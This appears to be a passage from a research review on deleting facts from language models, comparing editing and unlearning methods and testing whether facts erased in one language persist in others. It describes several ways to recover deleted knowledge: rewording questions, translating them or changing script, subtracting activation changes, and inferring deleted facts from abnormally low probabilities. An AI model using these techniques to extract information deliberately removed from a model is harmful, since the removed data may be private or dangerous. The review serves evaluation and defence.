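Researchers have also used editors to delete facts. The most common approach keeps the editing procedure but replaces the new fact with an uninformative answer. Patil and colleagues used the word "dummy", which worked better than "I don't know". After MEMIT edits of this kind to GPT-J, their attack on the intermediate layers still recovered 89 per cent of the ZsRE answers. They then trained the edits to make the intermediate layers as uncertain as possible. With ROME on CounterFact, this reduced the attack's recovery rate from 37 to 1.7 per cent, but rewording the questions still recovered 28 per cent of the answers, almost the same as before.

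Li and colleagues instead edited the model to refuse to answer. They tried to make Llama2-7B forget 40 facts from its original training, and compared editors with standard unlearning methods. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. The model scored 0.82 before any change.

| Method | Facts to forget | The same facts, reworded | Facts to keep |
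|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

WISE puts edits in a separate side memory, gradient difference adds training on the facts to keep, and DPO trains the model to prefer refusals. AlphaEdit had the best balance between forgetting and keeping facts, although it sometimes produced strange tokens rather than a refusal. With ROME and MEMIT, the model seems to have forgotten everything because 40 edits broke it. Combining several questions into one edit with a single refusal largely fixed this. With 80 facts and five questions per edit, ROME and MEMIT came close to AlphaEdit on a combined score for forgetting and keeping.

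Li and colleagues recovered more of the answer after AlphaEdit, WISE, gradient difference and DPO when they reworded the question. Translating the question changes the wording further, so it might recover even more, but we can't tell how much from these scores.

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared edited models with one that was never trained on the facts. This comparison is practical with TOFU, a dataset about fictional authors, because researchers train the model on the facts themselves. They tested whether the two models differed in how they scored correct and incorrect answers. With "dummy" as the target, ROME passed, with a p-value of 0.121, above the 0.05 threshold. None of the standard unlearning methods passed.

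But ROME had also damaged the model badly. The edited model's combined score for everything else was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the model that had never learned the facts. Its ROUGE score on questions about the authors it was supposed to remember was 0.089, compared with 0.976 for the other model. Passing the test means only that the outputs showed no clear difference on one measure. If such a model failed to answer in Chinese, the most likely reason would be general damage.

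The practice continues in 2026 with *GROM*, which presents a new unlearning method based on a direct weight edit and compares it with ROME, MEMIT and two other editors on TOFU and ZsRE. Both datasets are in English, as are the main experiments by Patil, Li, Hossain and their colleagues. These experiments test whether an editor can erase a fact from English answers, but not whether the fact remains available in another language.

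## Direct tests: erasing a fact in one language and asking in another

If deletion behaves like editing, a fact erased in English should still be available in Chinese. Five studies from 2026 tested this by erasing facts in one language and asking about them in others. Many of the deletions had much weaker effects in the other languages. Some affected every language tested, but those usually also destroyed knowledge the model should have kept.

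### How the tests work

Nearly all the tests use implanted facts. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts that can't have been in its pretraining data, delete some of them in one language, and then ask about them in several. They can also train a reference model without the deleted facts, which is rarely practical for facts from pretraining.

Four of the five studies use translations of TOFU, which has 20 questions on each of 200 fictional authors. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) deletes two authors from a model that had learned all 200 in ten languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tests 174 combinations of language and script. Xiang and colleagues varied the language in which the model learned the facts, and *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* compares seven erasing methods.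 The fifth study, *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), uses real events that happened after the model's release. It pairs each fact to delete with a similar one to keep, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton.

| Study | Models | Languages | Facts deleted | Main methods | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues | Aya-Expanse-8B | 10 | 2 of 200 authors | Gradient difference, NPO | Probability of the right answer, compared with before |
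| Xiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma2-9B | 5 | 2 of 200 authors | DPO | Whether the reply has the same meaning as the right answer |
| *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* | Llama, Mistral and Aya families | 5, two of them also in Latin script | 20 of 200 authors | Seven, including UNLEARN | Statistical test on the model's outputs |
| Skow and colleagues | Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B | 174 | 20 of 200 authors | SimNPO, gradient difference, RMU | Probability of the right answer, compared with a reference model |
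| Shao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | Up to half of the facts taught | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO | Word overlap with the right answer |

Gradient ascent simply makes the right answers less probable. Gradient difference also trains the model normally on facts to keep, so it minimises

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -\mathrm{CE}(D_{\text{forget}}) + \mathrm{CE}(D_{\text{keep}})$$

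where CE (cross-entropy) is the usual training loss.

NPO (negative preference optimisation) also makes the right answer less probable, but pushes less hard as it succeeds. If $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and $\beta$ is a setting, the loss for one answer is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

Differentiating this gives a gradient $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times as large as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the value that Farashah and colleagues used, the factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the answer is 100 times less probable. SimNPO is a later variant of NPO. RMU instead trains the model so that questions about the deleted facts disrupt its internal state at one layer.

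### Deletions that stay mostly in one language

Farashah and colleagues found that deleting a fact mainly affected the language in which they deleted it, and the pattern was similar for all three of their methods. In one example, the fictional author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt. After they deleted this fact in English, the model answered in English that he had won the "Pearl of the Persia award", but it still gave the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

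But some of the exceptions are large. After a deletion in Russian, the probability of the right answers in English fell to 0.20 of its earlier value. After a deletion in English, the probability in Russian fell to 0.38 of its earlier value. These are averages per token, so the effect on a complete answer is much greater. If every token in a ten-token answer became 0.38 times as probable, the whole answer would be about 16,000 times less probable. The model might still give the same fact in other words, but a ratio of 0.38 suggests that the deletion in English also affected Russian.

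For a clearer measure of what survives, Skow and colleagues compared each model with a reference model that never learned the deleted facts. They define the remaining access as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where $p_{FT}$ is the average probability of the right answer before deletion, $p_U$ the probability after it, and $p_O$ the probability in the reference model. If these are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10, half of the access remains. They taught each model the facts in one of 27 languages, then deleted them in the same language, stopping once about 95 per cent of the access there had gone. Without that rule, a method could appear to work well across languages simply by running for longer and doing more damage.

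| Method | Access removed in the source language | Removed when the question is translated | Removed when question and answer are translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |

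Skow and colleagues report that under 20 per cent of the other combinations of question language and answer language lost access to the facts as fully as the source language did. The table uses an easier standard, at least 90 per cent removal, which RMU met in 18 per cent of the other languages and gradient difference in 71 per cent. But gradient difference removed more than 100 per cent of the access on average, so the right answers became less probable than in a model that had never learned them.

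These models had learned the facts in only one language. In another experiment, nine models each learned the facts in six languages, and SimNPO then deleted them in one. On average, 72 to 88 per cent of the access survived in the other five languages, compared with about 18 per cent for SimNPO in the table. The two experiments cover different languages, but the gap is so large that learning a fact separately in each language probably makes it much harder to delete. Oji and colleagues' experiment with Persian training data supports this, since much of what their model could answer in Persian depended on Persian text. The medieval example is probably closer to the six-language case, because a model could learn about manors from both English and Chinese text.

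A deletion can fail to carry over even between two scripts of the same language. Skow and colleagues deleted facts using Hindi questions in Latin script, then asked the same questions in Devanagari, with the answers in Devanagari both times. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin script, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. The model could still state the fact in Hindi, so the deletion must have acted largely on how it handled the Latin-script question.

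### Deletions that reach every language

Shao and colleagues found that erasure spread much more widely across languages, even though their model had learned the facts in all ten. They tested whether the model could still give the facts using ROUGE-L, which compares the order of words in the reply and the right answer and gives 1 for a perfect match. Scores were close to zero in every language after gradient ascent in English or Japanese, but averaged 0.221 in the other languages after gradient ascent in Arabic.

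Direction mattered even more with gradient difference. Deleting facts in Bengali left access at 0.519 in English, while deleting them in English left it at only 0.009 in Bengali, so a test in one direction doesn't predict the result in the other.

The table gives the average ROUGE-L scores when the aim was to delete the facts in all languages.

| Model | Deleted facts, source language | Deleted facts, other languages | Facts to keep, source language | Facts to keep, other languages |
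|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never taught the deleted facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

On average, the deletions went too far in both the source language and the other languages. A model that never learned the deleted facts scores 0.21 on them, since a wrong answer can share some words with the right one, and every method in the table scores below that in both columns for deleted facts. Shao and colleagues instead conclude that forgetting transfers incompletely, because the deleted facts score higher in other languages than in the source language.

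Deletion is incomplete only in particular pairs of languages. If 0.21 is the floor, the score of 0.519 in English after a Bengali deletion means that about 56 per cent of the original access remained. The score of 0.009 in Bengali after an English deletion is far below the floor, which suggests that the deletion disrupted the model's Bengali answers more generally.

### Removal or general damage

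Gradient ascent scored almost the same on facts to delete and facts to keep, so the forgetting it spread across languages was not selective. NPO preserved the facts to keep well in the source language, where they scored 0.74, but their score fell by about half in other languages. A researcher who tested only the facts to delete would count both methods' forgetting in other languages as successful propagation.

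The most extreme case comes from another part of the benchmark, where the aim was to delete facts in only one language. After NPO in Arabic, the facts meant to be kept scored 0.596 in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in the other nine languages, where such facts had typically scored about 0.80 before deletion. This is probably because the training data's only facts to keep were in Arabic, so nothing protected such facts in the other languages.

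In Farashah and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the knowledge the model was meant to keep suffered most in the language of the deletion. They deleted only 1 per cent of the facts and trained on the other 99 per cent, while Shao and colleagues used equal numbers of facts to delete and facts to keep. The size of the deletion may partly explain the different results. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* compares deletions of 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the facts, and the largest led to the worst forgetting and the sharpest conflict with general ability.

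The results for Japanese are another reason to doubt that gradient ascent spreads true forgetting across languages. In Skow and colleagues' experiment with six languages in different scripts, Japanese was the least effective single language for deletion in all three model families. After SimNPO in Japanese, 91 to 94 per cent of the access remained in the other languages. So Japanese probably has no special connection to the other nine languages in Shao and colleagues' benchmark. The difference between the two studies' results more likely comes from gradient ascent, which destroys so much that the starting language hardly matters.

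The French author example also shows how damage can look like propagation. After Farashah and colleagues deleted the fact in French, the model answered the French question by repeating "Kaité Mahfouz" over and over, and the English question by naming a nonexistent "Kaitan Mahfouz Award". Neither reply mentioned the Prix Goncourt, but the model had plainly lost more than that one fact.

Damage also makes it hard to interpret the comparison of seven methods in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. In it, Lizzo and Heck count a deletion as successful if a statistical test gives a p-value above 0.1. The test presumably compares each model with one that never learned the facts, as in the original TOFU test. They describe it as a comparison with the original model, but that model itself gets a p-value of about $10^{-15}$ in English.

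After facts were deleted from Llama 3 in English, only UNLEARN passed the test in Spanish. UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method, finds a small set of weight directions associated with the facts and removes them. Five of the other methods cut the model's general score in Spanish from 0.59 to below 0.10. A model this damaged fails the test whether or not it still has the facts, because its outputs differ from those of an undamaged model without them, so these failures don't show that the facts remained. FLAT, the remaining method, kept a general score of 0.42 and still failed by a wide margin, which is better evidence of incomplete deletion.

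Deleting the facts in every language is the obvious remedy, but it also weakens the model's recall of facts it should keep. The table gives Skow and colleagues' averages for the nine models that had learned the facts in six languages. A full disclosure is a reply that gives every part of the deleted answer. The last column shows how much the average probability of a right answer fell on questions about facts to keep.

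| Languages used for deletion | Full disclosures | Gibberish | Damage to facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Deleting facts in all six languages produced more than five times as much gibberish as deleting them only in English. Skow and colleagues also warn of more damage to facts the model should keep, but this damage increased only in comparison with deletion in the best three languages. It was about the same as after deletion in English alone (0.130 against 0.129). Even after deletion in all six languages, nearly one reply in seven still contained the whole answer, although removal was about 95 per cent by the probability measure.

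### Shared representations and recovery

Deletion can also spread for reasons other than damage. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, then used DPO to make it refuse questions about some of them. The scores below are percentages of replies that mean the same as the right answer, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Language in which the model learned the facts | Score in that language before deletion | Change after deletion in that language | Change after deletion in English |
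|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 |

The Turkish result is surprising because the model could answer only 11 per cent of the questions in English before the deletion. Training it to refuse those English questions removed more than half of its right answers in Turkish. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model can retrieve a fact internally from an English question even when it fails to state that fact in English.

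To test this, they asked questions in one language and told the model to answer in the language it had learned the facts in. A model taught in English improved by 61 points on German questions when it could answer in English. Across the 20 ordered language pairs, those with larger gains tended to show stronger transfer of deletion, with a Pearson correlation of 0.50. This correlation supports a link between shared access to facts and shared forgetting, but it accounts for only a quarter of the variation. The gain is also measured from the model's replies, so it is indirect evidence about the model's internal representations.

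Skow and colleagues' method, COVER, uses internal similarity more directly. It compares how a model represents translations of harmless questions, then chooses the languages for deletion that seem closest to the rest. On new facts from TOFU, this made the deleted facts 7.8 to 27.3 per cent less accessible in the other languages than an average choice of three languages did. On news articles with human translations, the improvement was at most 6.1 per cent, so similarity seems to predict where a deletion will spread, but not very strongly.

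*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* provides more direct evidence from experiments that remove weight directions identified by UNLEARN. Removing the directions shared by all languages made the model pass the forgetting test in every language, with little loss of general ability. Removing the directions specific to one language had a strong effect only in that language. This suggests that the model uses both shared and language-specific components to recall an implanted fact. But the test compares only outputs, so the information might still be recoverable.

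The one test on material from pretraining also found that the effect spread widely across languages. Farashah and colleagues trained Aya to choose "Unknown" instead of national stereotypes in English multiple-choice questions, and stereotyped answers became less common in all ten languages. But choosing "Unknown" is a general habit that the model could apply in French or Hindi without losing the association behind the stereotype, so we can't tell from this result whether a pretrained fact such as "manorial economy" would disappear from Chinese.

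Even a successful deletion may only suppress a fact. Xiang and colleagues tried to reverse their deletions without retraining the model or using the deleted facts. They made a second model unlearn a different group of authors and measured how this changed its internal state on English questions. They then subtracted that change from the first model's internal state while it was answering.

Subtracting this change recovered about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma. The researchers measured the change only on questions about other authors, so it couldn't have supplied the deleted facts. Subtracting random changes of the same size recovered much less. Although they measured the change in English, subtracting it also restored answers in other languages. They found the same general pattern after gradient ascent and NPO.

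The 50 and 90 per cent figures are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention by testing it on the deleted facts. The intervention also requires access to the model's internal state, which a chatbot user wouldn't have. But the results are strong evidence of suppression, and a fact that is merely suppressed in English could also survive in Chinese without a separate Chinese record.

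### How deletion compares with editing

Script affects how well both edits and deletions carry over between languages. ROME's edits barely transferred between Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related but have different scripts. Xiang and colleagues found that deleting facts in English affected facts learned in Turkish, which uses the same script as English, much more than facts learned in Russian, which is in the same language family as English but uses a different script.

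Rewriting a language in Latin script is an even cleaner test, because the grammar and vocabulary stay the same. UNLEARN's English deletion from Llama 3 passed in romanised Hindi (p = 0.174) but failed in Devanagari (p = 0.040). In Aya 23, it passed in romanised Chinese (p = 0.153) but failed in Chinese characters (p = 0.046). These p-values don't measure how much of a fact remains, and they are fairly close to the cut-off. Still, they agree with the much larger difference that Skow and colleagues found between romanised and Devanagari Hindi.

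Grammar also seems to matter. Farashah and colleagues compared cross-lingual deletion with several measures of linguistic distance and found the strongest correlation for syntax, at 0.35 to 0.40. This gives some support to Verma and colleagues' suggestion that sentence structure affects how well edits transfer between languages. But syntax leaves at least 84 per cent of the variation unexplained, and languages with similar grammar often share vocabulary and script, which may partly account for the correlation.

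English is often the most effective source language for both operations. In Skow and colleagues' six-language experiment, it was the best single language for deletion in eight of the nine models. But in Farashah and colleagues' study, deleting facts in Russian affected English more than deleting them in English affected Russian, and in Xiang and colleagues' study, deleting facts in English had no effect on those learned in Chinese.

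The clearest difference is that deletion only has to disrupt recall of the old answer. This may be why an English deletion affected Turkish so strongly even though the model could barely answer in English.

English edits were weakest in distant languages such as Hindi and Urdu, but deleted facts often survived best in languages the models knew well. After RMU, they survived best in Russian for 27 of Skow and colleagues' 70 models and in English for 10. Part of the reason is that Skow and colleagues considered only languages in which the model had clear access to the facts before deletion, which excluded many low-resource languages. A deletion check that concentrated on low-resource languages could miss the easiest way to recover a fact.

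### What a multilingual check should measure

If an engineer deletes "manorial economy" in English, the model should be tested in Chinese both before and after the deletion, as with an edit. The first test confirms that the model answers 庄园经济, and the second checks whether it still gives that answer in any wording.

The test also needs a floor, which is the score of a model that doesn't know the fact. For implanted facts, researchers can use a model that never learned them. For a fact from pretraining, they could use the model's own score on similar facts that it didn't know. A score well below the floor is a warning sign, because an unusually low probability for the right answer may reveal what someone tried to delete. In Shao and colleagues' tests, an attacker could use these low probabilities to tell deleted facts from facts the model had never seen. After NPO, the standard attack scored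 0.198, where 0.5 is chance, so reversing its guesses would give about 0.80.

Retained knowledge needs testing in every language with questions close to the deleted fact, because general tests can miss damage to related facts. After gradient ascent aimed at one language, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, fell only from 80.9 to 78.7 per cent, but its ROUGE-L score on related facts in that language fell from 0.83 to 0.08.

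The results should include the worst language as well as the average, because someone trying to recover a fact needs only one language that works. In Skow and colleagues' tests, SimNPO removed 82 per cent of the access in the other languages on average, but 49 per cent remained in the worst one. The worst score should come from a language in which the model can still answer similar questions, so that a general failure in that language isn't mistaken for removal of the fact.

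Testing each question only with an answer in the same language is not enough either. Xiang and colleagues' models often did much better when they could answer in the language they had learned the facts in. But in Shao and colleagues' tests, where the model had learned the facts in all ten languages, making it answer in a different language from the question reduced the average score for deleted facts from 0.066 to 0.024. Engineers rarely know which languages a model learned a fact from, so a check should ask for answers both in the question's language and in other languages, and should vary the script and wording.

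All of these measures test what Lizzo and Heck call behavioural forgetting in their October 2026 paper on privacy. When the information is private or dangerous and the model's weights are public, testers should also retrain the model on related facts and intervene on its internal state, because both methods have recovered facts that ordinary questions could not.
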